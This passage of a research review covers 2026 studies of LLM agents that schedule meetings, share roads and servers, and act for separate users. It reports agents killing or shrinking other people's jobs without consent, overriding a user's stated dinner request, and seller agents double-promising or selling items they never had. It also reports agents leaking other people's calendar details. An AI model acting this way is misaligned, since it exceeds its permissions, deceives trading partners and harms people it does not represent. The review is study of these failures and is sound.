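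For each meeting, the agents first exchange messages. Agents outside the meeting can then move earlier appointments to help. Finally, each participant separately submits a slot and any changes to its own calendar. The meeting counts only if all three participants choose the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across calendars. In half of the 90 tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1. In the other half, the penalty is 1, 2 or 3, which the agents see as 1, 10 or 100. The displayed numbers are further apart because in trial runs the models often treated 1, 2 and 3 as nearly the same.

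For comparison, a conventional program with access to all the calendars computes the lowest-cost schedule. An agent's excess cost is its actual cost minus its cost under that schedule. The table shows the results for tasks with varied costs. "Uneven burden" measures how far an agent's excess cost is from its group's average, and leakage is a version of VPS, measured in slots.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Uneven burden | Leakage |
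|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| **Qwen 3.6 Plus** | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

When all errands cost the same, the models scheduled 77 to 93% of meetings and their excess costs were between 0.18 and 0.44. Different models played in the same games, so each model's results depend partly on its teammates.

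The excess costs can be misleadingly low because a meeting that the agents fail to schedule adds nothing to them. They can also be misleadingly high because an agent whose cost is lower than under the computed schedule counts as zero, not as a saving. A schedule with the same total cost, divided differently among the agents, therefore has a positive excess. This may partly explain the small values, but GPT-5.4 Mini's 1.49 is too far above the others to dismiss.

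Neither talking more nor talking first reliably lowered costs. Talking first was also worse for privacy: the first agent to speak about a meeting leaked 4.7 slots on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

### How much the models needed to share

Zou and colleagues also ran four simple protocols without language models on the same tasks. The results for varied costs show how much information matters.

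| What each participant tells the organiser | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Its cost for every slot** | 100% | 0.32 |
| **A score for each of up to 12 slots at a time** | 99% | 0.46 |
| **Yes or no to one slot at a time** | 63% | 3.64 |
| **A score for each of at most two slots at a time** | 49% | 2.08 |

The protocols also differ in other ways, and the last one, for example, gives up sooner. Still, the protocol that shares every cost scheduled more meetings than any of the models, using just two messages per meeting, and only Llama 4 Maverick had a lower excess cost. But it offers less privacy, because each meeting's organiser sees everyone's costs for the whole calendar.

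The models could not copy it because their instructions barred them from sharing their cost functions and required them to describe difficulty only in words. Some of their excess cost therefore comes from this privacy rule rather than from a failure to reason about schedules.

### When silence is unfair

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little but had the highest excess cost and the most uneven burdens. To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' messages. GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of only 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the others. It rarely said even "that would be difficult for me", which the instructions allowed.

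Suppose a morning meeting would make Ann move an errand, causing 3 units of inconvenience, while an afternoon meeting would make Ben move one, causing 1 unit. If both say only that they can make either time, the group has no reason to prefer the afternoon. It may choose the morning, which causes 2 more units of inconvenience and puts all of it on Ann. A hint from Ann that mornings are hard would have been enough for the group to choose the afternoon.

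Privacy and fairness don't always conflict. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest leakage and the most even burdens. Zou and colleagues conclude that what matters is the kind of information an agent withholds. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one model that may also be worse at scheduling for other reasons. A better test would be to instruct GPT-5.4 Mini to mention its costs and see whether its burdens evened out.

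The leakage figures are probably too low for all the models, because they rely on each agent's own account of how its beliefs changed. Another language model that read the same messages found more than twice as much leakage. In a separate set of games with 36,858 messages, agents passed on a third agent's availability about 7,000 times, so a person's privacy can depend on other people's assistants. Agents revealed the nature of an appointment, such as a medical visit, only 35 times in those games, and never in the main tests.

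### If agents may lie

All these methods assume honest agents. Grinshpoun's agents follow the protocol even when it makes them worse off. Léauté and Faltings assume agents are "honest, but curious", meaning they follow the rules but try to learn whatever they can. Zou and colleagues leave deliberate misreporting to future work.

Self-interested agents have a reason to exaggerate when asked how inconvenient a slot is. In the example with two slots, Ben could rate the inconvenience of moving his errand at 4 instead of 1. The group would then choose the morning, which spares Ben an inconvenience of 1 but gives Ann one of 3. If Ann expects this, she will exaggerate too, and the group can no longer use the reports to find the less inconvenient slot. Encryption doesn't help, because it hides Ben's figure without checking whether it is true.

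Léauté and Faltings point out that falsely claiming to be busy too often may leave no possible time for the meeting, and falsely claiming to be free may lead to a time the person can't attend. These risks don't deter Ben, because his exaggeration leaves both slots open. Payments like those in a VCG auction would deter him, but they require finding the exact best schedule, and colleagues may not want to pay each other over meeting times.

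One protocol that Zou and colleagues tested uses points instead of money. Participants score each proposed slot from 0 (impossible) to 11 (free). A participant loses no points for calling a slot free but loses 10 for calling it barely acceptable, and gets them back only if the group chooses that slot. Ben would therefore lose points if he exaggerated how inconvenient the afternoon was to avoid meeting then. He could still call it impossible without losing points, although the protocol gives a bonus for having several workable slots. The programs that ran this protocol always reported honestly, so the tests did not measure how well the points deter lying.

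## AI agents choosing between two roads or two servers

Agents that want the same thing and know the same facts have no reason to mislead each other, unlike people negotiating over meeting times, who have different calendars and may each gain by hiding or exaggerating something. But these agents can still do badly when a task requires them to make different choices, because agents built on the same model tend to choose alike. In two sets of experiments from 2026, groups of language models wasted much of a shared resource even though a good equilibrium was available.

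### Two identical roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 commuters who chose each morning between two identical roads. Each commuter was a separate copy of GPT-5.4-mini. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes

20 + 80n/N minutes.

If the commuters split evenly, everyone travels for 60 minutes. This is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would be one of 26 on the other road and would take 61.6 minutes. It is also the best joint plan. If a share p of the commuters takes one of the roads, the average trip takes

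60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes,

which is lowest when p is one half. On Pigou's and Braess's roads, selfish drivers settle into an equilibrium that is worse than the best plan, but here they would lose nothing by settling into an even split. Even if every commuter tossed a coin each morning, the average trip would take only 60.8 minutes.

Each agent saw which road it had taken on the last five days and how long its trips had lasted. It also received a traffic broadcast. The researchers tested four versions of the broadcast and ran each one ten times, for 60 days each time.

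| Broadcast | What the agents did | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nearly all switched roads every day | 96 min |
| **Yesterday's travel times** | About 70% took the road that had been faster | 71 min |
| **Tip naming the less crowded road** | Split fairly evenly | 64 min |
| **Tip plus a warning that many drivers may follow it** | About 96% crowded onto one road | 95 min |

Without a broadcast, small imbalances grew. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. The next day, all 29 agents on the slower road switched, but 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. After that, almost the whole group moved back and forth between the roads.

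### A warning that defeats itself

The warning caused a different failure. The agents apparently expected other drivers to rush to the quiet road, so they avoided it and it stayed quiet. With 47 agents on the crowded road and 3 on the quiet one, each of the 47 took 95.2 minutes. Any one of them could have cut that to 26.4 minutes by switching alone. The crowded state was therefore not an equilibrium, yet none of the ten groups escaped it when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. In similar runs with 20 agents, the few that tried the quiet road typically went back to the crowded one the next day.

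The researchers analysed the agents' stated reasons in one run and found that 89% mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, but the agents' behaviour was consistent with the reasons they gave.

The crowding eased after the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31. Almost everyone moved to the empty road that day, so trips were as slow as before, but the average trip fell to around 70 minutes over the following days.

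More information could also make trips longer. Adding yesterday's travel times to a simple road recommendation raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents then took the recommended road.

A warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when everyone received travel times, and 65 when five agents received the tip and warning instead. About 70% of agents with travel times took the quieter road, compared with 4% of agents with the warning. If 30% of the group receives the warning, about 50% should take the quieter road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%). This estimate leaves out day-to-day variation, so it predicts a more even split than the agents achieved, but it explains why giving agents different messages can help.

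### Other models on the same roads

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not meet the researchers' definition of being stuck on one road. The warning pushed copies of these models away from the quiet road too, but it added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's trips and 5 minutes to Gemini's.

The original model, GPT-5.4-mini, did better when it reasoned before answering. With the warning, it averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with about 92 in the matching runs without reasoning. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse when it reasoned. At its default reasoning setting, it got stuck even with the plain tip, averaging 92 minutes, but it didn't get stuck when it answered without reasoning.

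In all four versions, the prompt included an instruction to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information, and this may have made these failures more likely.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, and paid them more for shorter trips. Their trips averaged 62 minutes both when they were given travel times and when they were given the tip and warning, the same as if they had chosen by tossing coins. GPT-5.4-mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

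Some people consistently took the road that had been quieter the day before and others consistently avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. Almost all the agents, however, responded to the warning in the same way.

A further 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
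|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| **10** | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| **15** | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

If 15 agents all take one road, the best that five people can do for the group is to take the other. Their trips then last 40 minutes and the agents' last 80, for an average of 70. The people came close to this because they tended to switch roads after a slow day and stay after a fast one, which didn't require knowing how many agents they faced. At the end they guessed on average that 63 to 69% of their group were AI agents, when the true share ranged from 25 to 75%.

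With ten agents, the group's average of 62 minutes looks as good as an all-human group's, but the agents' trips were 9 minutes longer than the people's. If these had been real trips, people who relied on an agent would have travelled for longer because of its mistakes, while those who chose for themselves would have benefited.

### Nine jobs and two servers

The road experiments prompted agents to think about other drivers. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) instead gave agents only facts about the resource. Each agent had one computing job to finish before a deadline. In each round, it could send the job to server A, send it to server B or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could process, a lottery decided which ones it accepted.

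In the main test, nine jobs remain with one round to go. Server A can process six jobs and server B two. Server A has broken down and recovered, but an outdated status report still lists it as unavailable. Every agent sees a correct record that A has just completed a job.

With Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine agents chose server A in each of the 24 groups. A completed six jobs, B was idle, and three jobs missed the deadline, although two of them could have met it. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completing an average of 4.9 jobs.

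When all nine agents choose A, each has a 6/9 (67%) chance of success. An agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. Another possible split is seven agents choosing A and two choosing B.

| | Chance of success | Chance after switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent at A** | 6/7 (86%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| **Agent at B** | 100% | 6/8 (75%) |

Under the best joint plan, no agent gains by switching servers, and the servers complete eight jobs, the most they can. Each agent also has a better chance of getting its job done than when all nine choose A. The agents missed this plan, even though it is both an equilibrium and a Pareto improvement.

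The prompts gave the servers' capacities but not the number of jobs left. Adding that number didn't solve the problem. Haiku still chose A every time, while Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

Crowding costs nothing when there is enough capacity or time. With n jobs, h rounds left and capacities a and b, the number of jobs lost when everyone keeps choosing A is

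min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, h·a).

For nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. It is zero with six jobs or with a second round. In tests of these two changes with Haiku and Luna, the loss disappeared in every group.

### Why identical agents collide

Agents that use the same model and receive the same input have the same probability of making each choice, as if they were all rolling copies of one loaded die. If each of the nine agents chooses A with probability p, the expected number of completed jobs is

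Σ_m (9 choose m)·p^m·(1 − p)^(9−m)·[min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)],

where m is the number that choose A. This reaches its maximum of 7.40 at p = 0.74. A single rule for everyone therefore can't guarantee eight jobs, and the rule "always choose A" completes only six.

*Theory of Scene* proves a related limit for agents that must each take a different target. If N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that no two collide is at most

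(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K).

If two identical agents choose independently between two roads or two servers, the chance that they pick different ones is at most one half. The chance that they pick the same one can be as high as 1, so being identical helps when agents need to match but hurts when they need to split up.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by asking 301 people and 16 language models available in late 2025 to name things such as a city or a colour. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer.

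| Instruction | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Name any** | 14% | 58% |
| **Give the same answer as the other** | 31% | 72% |
| **Give a different answer from the other** | 4% | 27% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should name something obscure, but copies of the same model could settle on the same obscure answer. When told to give different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Making the models' output more random or pairing different models reduced matching, but also made it harder for the models to match when they were supposed to.

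Such similarity can make results worse even when no resource is congested. In a numerical example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI to screen job applicants. If both systems rely on CVs, 69% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. The share rises to 73% if one system relies on equally informative letters instead, because the two systems then make different mistakes.

### Numbers that tell agents apart

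In the server study, Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's input, without saying what it was for. They compared giving all nine agents in a group the same number with giving each a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
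| **GPT-6 Luna** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The researchers used the same 24 numbers in both conditions and showed each number to nine agents, so only the grouping changed. Sol agents chose A about equally often in both conditions, 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they didn't. But when a group shared a number, its agents tended to make the same choice. Seven of the 24 Sol groups sent most of their jobs to B and completed only two to four. When the numbers differed, groups usually split between A and B.

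Sol seems to have used a rule of its own. In a separate test, none of the 150 agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 with higher numbers did.

A distinguishing label doesn't help if the agents ignore it. Each road agent already had one, the commuter number in its prompt. If odd numbers had taken one road and even numbers the other, the split would have been perfect. In *Theory of Scene*, calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't stop two copies from repeatedly choosing the same target. When the prompt also told agents to work out a division of labour from their roles and the scene, they succeeded in 99.6% of tests, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's choices.

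Designers can also supply the rule. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and all the others to choose A. Sol and Haiku followed this exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, short of eight because some groups had more agents below 0.22 than others. Numbering the jobs from 1 to 9 and sending only jobs 8 and 9 to B would remove that variation, so the servers would always complete eight.

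A rule that covers only some agents can make the outcome worse. When the researchers told agents with low numbers to choose B and let the rest choose freely, Luna's average fell from 6.25 jobs to 5.25, because more than half of those free to choose also chose B.

Unlike the joint plans for radio licences or meetings, these methods don't require agents to reveal their preferences, because the nine jobs are interchangeable. If one job were much more urgent than the others, a random number couldn't reserve a particular place for it, and someone would have to find out which job it was. Whoever writes the rule still needs to know the servers' capacities and roughly how many jobs are waiting.

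### Whether more intelligence makes it worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that can serve C of them, where C ranges from 1 to 6. The system overloads if more than C agents request the resource.

Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent flips a biased coin. The others add learning from rewards, a mix of different language models, or both, and the most elaborate also lets agents form groups with similar agents. The models are very small by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters. When the capacity C was below 4, the simplest population overloaded least. When C was 4 or more, the most elaborate populations did best, with almost no overload when capacity was plentiful. In larger groups of 11 and 15 agents, the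 crossover also came when capacity was about half the group size.

This is weak evidence about intelligence because Johnson built the most important piece of information, the resource's capacity, into the simplest agents. They requested the resource with probability C/7, exactly the rate the capacity allows, while the language-model agents never saw the capacity.

The crossover also has a simple explanation. In the two most elaborate populations, an agent requests the resource with probability

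d·f + (1 − d)(1 − f),

where f is the probability, based on its model's forecast, that demand will stay within capacity, and d is the agent's tendency to follow that forecast. The values of d start evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If all the models made the same forecast, the average of this expression would be exactly one half, whatever the forecast was. So about 3.5 of the seven agents would request the resource regardless of its capacity. Learning later changes d, but Johnson reports that when capacity is plentiful, demand in the most elaborate population stays around 3 to 4.

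Agents that tossed fair coins would produce the same crossover. The table gives the calculated chance of overload.

| Capacity | Each requests with probability C/7 | Each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 26% | 94% |
| **2** | 32% | 77% |
| **3** | 35% | 50% |
| **4** | 36% | 23% |
| **5** | 36% | 6% |

At a capacity of 1, Johnson's most elaborate population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% expected if each agent flipped a fair coin. The overload rate also overstates the population's success at high capacity, because it doesn't count unused places. If an average of 3.5 agents request a resource that can serve five, an average of 1.5 places go unused.

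Johnson also reports that some individuals profit while the group fails. In the most elaborate population, at a capacity of 1, agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84% of the time. But holding back during an overload also counts as a win. Since the system overloaded in more than nine rounds out of ten, most of these wins can't have given the agent any of the resource.

Johnson cites an experiment with larger models as further support. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, told four agents that a resource could serve two of them. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and 31% for coin tosses. However, the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added, and personality had a larger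 effect than model size. In groups of three sharing a resource that could serve one, cautious agents overloaded it 25% of the time and optimistic ones 89%.

The scoring rule also rewards agents for requesting too often. Against three opponents who each decide by coin toss, an agent that requests the resource wins half the time, while one that holds back wins one time in eight. If all four agents choose at random with the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to request about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this equilibrium. Much of the gap between the models and the coin tosses could therefore come from a conflict of interest rather than from agents thinking alike.

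In another experiment, stronger models did better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play a single round of various games without communicating, and told each model that its opponent was a copy of itself. In nearly every type of game, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the worst symmetric equilibrium, in which both players follow the same strategy. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions. Among the eleven smaller models (1 to 14 billion parameters), size didn't predict success.

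Results were worse in teams of four to six agents with three possible actions each, where most of the smaller models scored below equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost, so the good results for pairs may not carry over to larger groups.

These experiments don't show that more intelligence generally improves or worsens outcomes. Reasoning shortened GPT-5.4-mini's trips but lengthened GPT-6 Luna's. In the server study, Sol used more reasoning effort than Haiku, but when the copies had no numbers, Sol's crowded onto one server just as completely as Haiku's. When each copy had a different number, Sol's copies spread out but Haiku's did not.

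## One AI agent per user against one agent for all users

The nine jobs in the server experiment were interchangeable, so it didn't matter whose job missed the deadline. When each AI agent works for a different person, some requests matter more than others, and somebody may have to give way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve all users. This comparison is the most direct test so far of separate against joint decisions by current AI models.

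A coordinator in these experiments is one agent that receives every user's request and makes all the decisions. In a silent team, each user has their own agent, and the agents can't message one another. In a team with messages, called simply a team below, they can. The researchers used four settings with 77 scenarios in total:

- **Compute budget:** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared allowance of tokens, the units of text that language models process. The allowance is too small for all the jobs.
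- **Merge queue:** Four people each want a fix added to shared software before a release deadline, but the one or two machines that test the fixes can't get through them all.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the patient who had it.
- **Group bookings:** 4 to 16 people order food under a shared spending cap or split the cost of a trip, and one of them has made a special request.

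The table shows average results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked. The last row gives the percentage of runs that honoured the special request, so it measures one user's result rather than the group's total.

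| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Merge queue** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic** | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| **Group bookings** | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

Silent teams managed only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) on the compute budget, and they rarely honoured the special request in group bookings. Qwen3.8-max and two versions of GPT-5.6 also did worse in teams overall, though not in every scenario. Qwen teams, for example, beat their coordinator in 7 of 25 compute-budget scenarios. The researchers chose the values of the jobs themselves, but these counts hardly changed when they tried 1,000 other sets of values with the same order of priority.

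### A budget for a third of the work

In one compute-budget scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia has 40 tests that will inform a launch decision, Viktor has ten runs for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks and Rosa has a two-stage build. All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speed they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Most of the jobs need 15 hours, so if nobody intervenes, they will be only about a third done by then and will score nothing, because unfinished jobs don't count. This helps explain the silent teams' results.

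The budget could instead cover all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's runs. Omar told his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary, and Rosa said her build could wait until Friday. Omar's and Rosa's agents could therefore have withdrawn jobs needing 162 million tokens without going against their users' wishes. Only Viktor would have had to give up something he insisted on. If the team fails, it is mostly because the agents did not coordinate concessions their users had already offered.

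### Jobs killed and orders overridden

On the compute budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. This interference hurt the people whose jobs were affected, but runs with it usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so it doesn't seem to be why teams did badly in total. It may even have saved tokens that would otherwise have gone to jobs that never finished.

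In group bookings, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65 to 77% of runs, depending on the model. For example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asked his colleagues not to spend their shared dinner budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain gluten-free sides were enough. The order then came to $91.90, just under the $92 limit. An agent that adds a certified dish for Darius overrides him, but it may be trying to help him rather than its own user. Overrides are also often temporary. Opus 5 teams restored the request before ordering in 45% of the runs with an override. Paliskara and colleagues don't claim that overrides caused the teams' poor results.

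### Agents that never act

Other losses can occur without conflict between users. On the compute budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of the GPT models. Staying passive didn't obviously benefit an agent's own user, whose jobs could also run out of tokens.

Larger teams scored lower, and they also had lower participation, later starts and more tokens used on unfinished jobs. However, the researchers used different scenarios for different team sizes, and we can't tell from a correlation how much each factor contributed.

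### Messages that arrive too late

In group bookings, an agent sees a new message only after its current turn ends, so it can place the order while a message is still unread. In 94 to 99% of completed orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. Teams honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had seen it and 19 to 36% of the time when it hadn't.

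Late messages evidently matter, but they explain only part of the gap. Even when the agent had seen the request, teams honoured it less often than the Claude coordinators did overall.

### Knowing without acting

At the clinic, agents can miss an urgent need when each holds only some of the facts. Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, rings one agent to move next week's blood test. His daughter rings another about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put Dennis on an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he needs an appointment today, but neither agent can tell this from its own call.

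When facts were scattered across calls like this, teams did worse than coordinators with all five models. The gap was largest with GPT-5.6-sol, where teams scored 57% and coordinators 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, those scores rose to 93% and 97%, so scattered information probably caused most of that model's gap.

It explains less of the loss for Opus 5, whose teams reached about 70% either way. For 80% of the patients they missed in the scattered scenarios, one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages didn't help either. Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams with messages in the same runs.

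### Separating the causes

A team differs from a coordinator in several ways at once: it has more agents, each agent knows less and serves only one user, and no agent has the final say. Comparing teams that can exchange messages with teams that can't isolates the effect of communication. To isolate the effect of competing interests, the researchers would have to give the team's agents a common goal and change nothing else.

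In one merge-queue test, the researchers told all four agents to treat the fixes as a single release, agree on an order early and put the most valuable work first. This raised the average result only from 81% to 84% for Opus 5 and from 78% to 80% for Sonnet 5, while the coordinators reached 92% and 93%. If the agents followed the instructions, competing goals explain little of the gap between them and the coordinators.

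Working out which fixes mattered most seems to have been harder. When two fixes made it into the release, the team merged the more valuable one first in only 19 to 49% of cases, compared with 97 to 100% for the coordinator. In another test, the researchers also told the agents to judge each fix by what its user said would happen if it missed the release. Opus 5 then averaged 96% and Sonnet 5 averaged 85%, although there were only five runs of each scenario.

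### Team leads, instructions and platform checks

Separate agents sometimes beat the coordinator once the researchers had changed their instructions.

| Setting | Change | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merge queue** | A lead, a priority order and an early cut | 97% | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| **Clinic** | Three extra instructions | 95.3% | 84.3% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
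| **Group bookings** | House rules | 58% | 88% | 61% | 75% |

The clinic instructions required agents to act on information about a patient even if another caller provided it, to book before ending the call, and not to send urgent patients away without a same-day appointment. The separate agents still made every decision. The coordinator didn't receive these rules, and might also have improved with them. The result therefore shows that a clear procedure can make up for the lack of joint control, but not that separate agents are better than a coordinator with the same instructions. The original comparison favoured the coordinator, because the researchers had selected clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well.

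The merge-queue remedy reintroduced some joint planning. The release manager ranked the four fixes, and a lead agent dropped the lowest-ranked one at the start. The coordinator never saw this ranking. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the ranking but no lead. But in the hardest scenario, a lead without guidance lowered the result from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5.

On the compute budget, adding a lead helped at every team size. Teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value. But these leads were also told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." Technical errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs with these leads from the results. In one version, only the lead could change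 jobs, which made it much like a coordinator.

Group bookings needed a different remedy. Paliskara and colleagues reran bookings that had previously failed. With no changes, agents honoured the request in 46% of the Opus 5 reruns and 30% of the Sonnet 5 reruns. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. When the booking platform refused orders from agents with unread messages, the rates rose to 73% for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. The house rules in the table were less reliable. They required agents to get a message from a person's agent before changing that person's items, but more than 90% of these overrides still came before any such message.

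Joint control therefore has a clear advantage over separate agents that have only their ordinary instructions, but designers can give separate agents part of that advantage by writing rules, ranking requests or changing the platform. When agents meet on a service run by someone else, there may be nobody with the authority to make these changes.

### What the coordinator learns and has to judge

To order dinner for Darius and his three colleagues, the coordinator could open all four people's food and health notes, while each separate agent could open only its own user's. Paliskara and colleagues don't penalise this exposure, so their scores favour the coordinator, just as CalBench's scheduling scores favour a program that can read every calendar.

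A coordinator also has to keep private information from users who shouldn't see it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several users at once. The models had to choose between conflicting instructions from people of different rank, guard confidential records, and schedule meetings. They often failed to keep their priorities consistent when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations grew longer. When scheduling, they sometimes chose a time prematurely or were slow to ask for missing information. The tests specified who outranked whom and who could see what. Weighing the conflicting wishes of users of equal rank would probably be harder.

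Another problem would arise if users were dishonest. The simulated researchers describe the importance of their jobs truthfully. If a real coordinator ranked jobs by these descriptions, Omar could move his routine checks up the list by claiming that a launch depended on them.

### Agents that trade for their users

Buyers and sellers usually need separate agents because they want different prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates markets in which language models represent up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's utility is the value of a purchase minus its price, and a purchase that lacks even one required item or amenity is worth nothing. Someone who values a meal with outdoor seating at $22 gains $12 by paying $10 for it, but loses $10 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

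The best models came close to the highest possible total for customers when the search tool gave them the three businesses that matched best, but they did worse with a more realistic one. Showing them 100 results instead of 3 lowered the customers' total by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

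The agents could avoid these losses by each choosing better on its own, so the losses are not a price of anarchy. In the best outcome, each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. Bansal and colleagues also attribute the losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees traded real belongings and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran versions of the market that randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently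 didn't notice their disadvantage.

A better price for one side only moves money from the other, so these price differences don't lower the group total. But Opus users completed about two more deals each, which suggests that weaker agents missed some trades that would have benefited both sides.

Sellers can do more damage by making promises they can't keep. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 days, then switched 20 of the agents to a different model for another week. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and all did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines.

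When the researchers also told agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised rose from 15% to 33%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from sales of items the sellers never had, so the agents gained directly by harming others. The study did not include a coordinator for comparison, but a platform that reserved items automatically could prevent many of the double promises, just as the check for unread messages prevented some premature orders.

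### Agents with incompatible instructions

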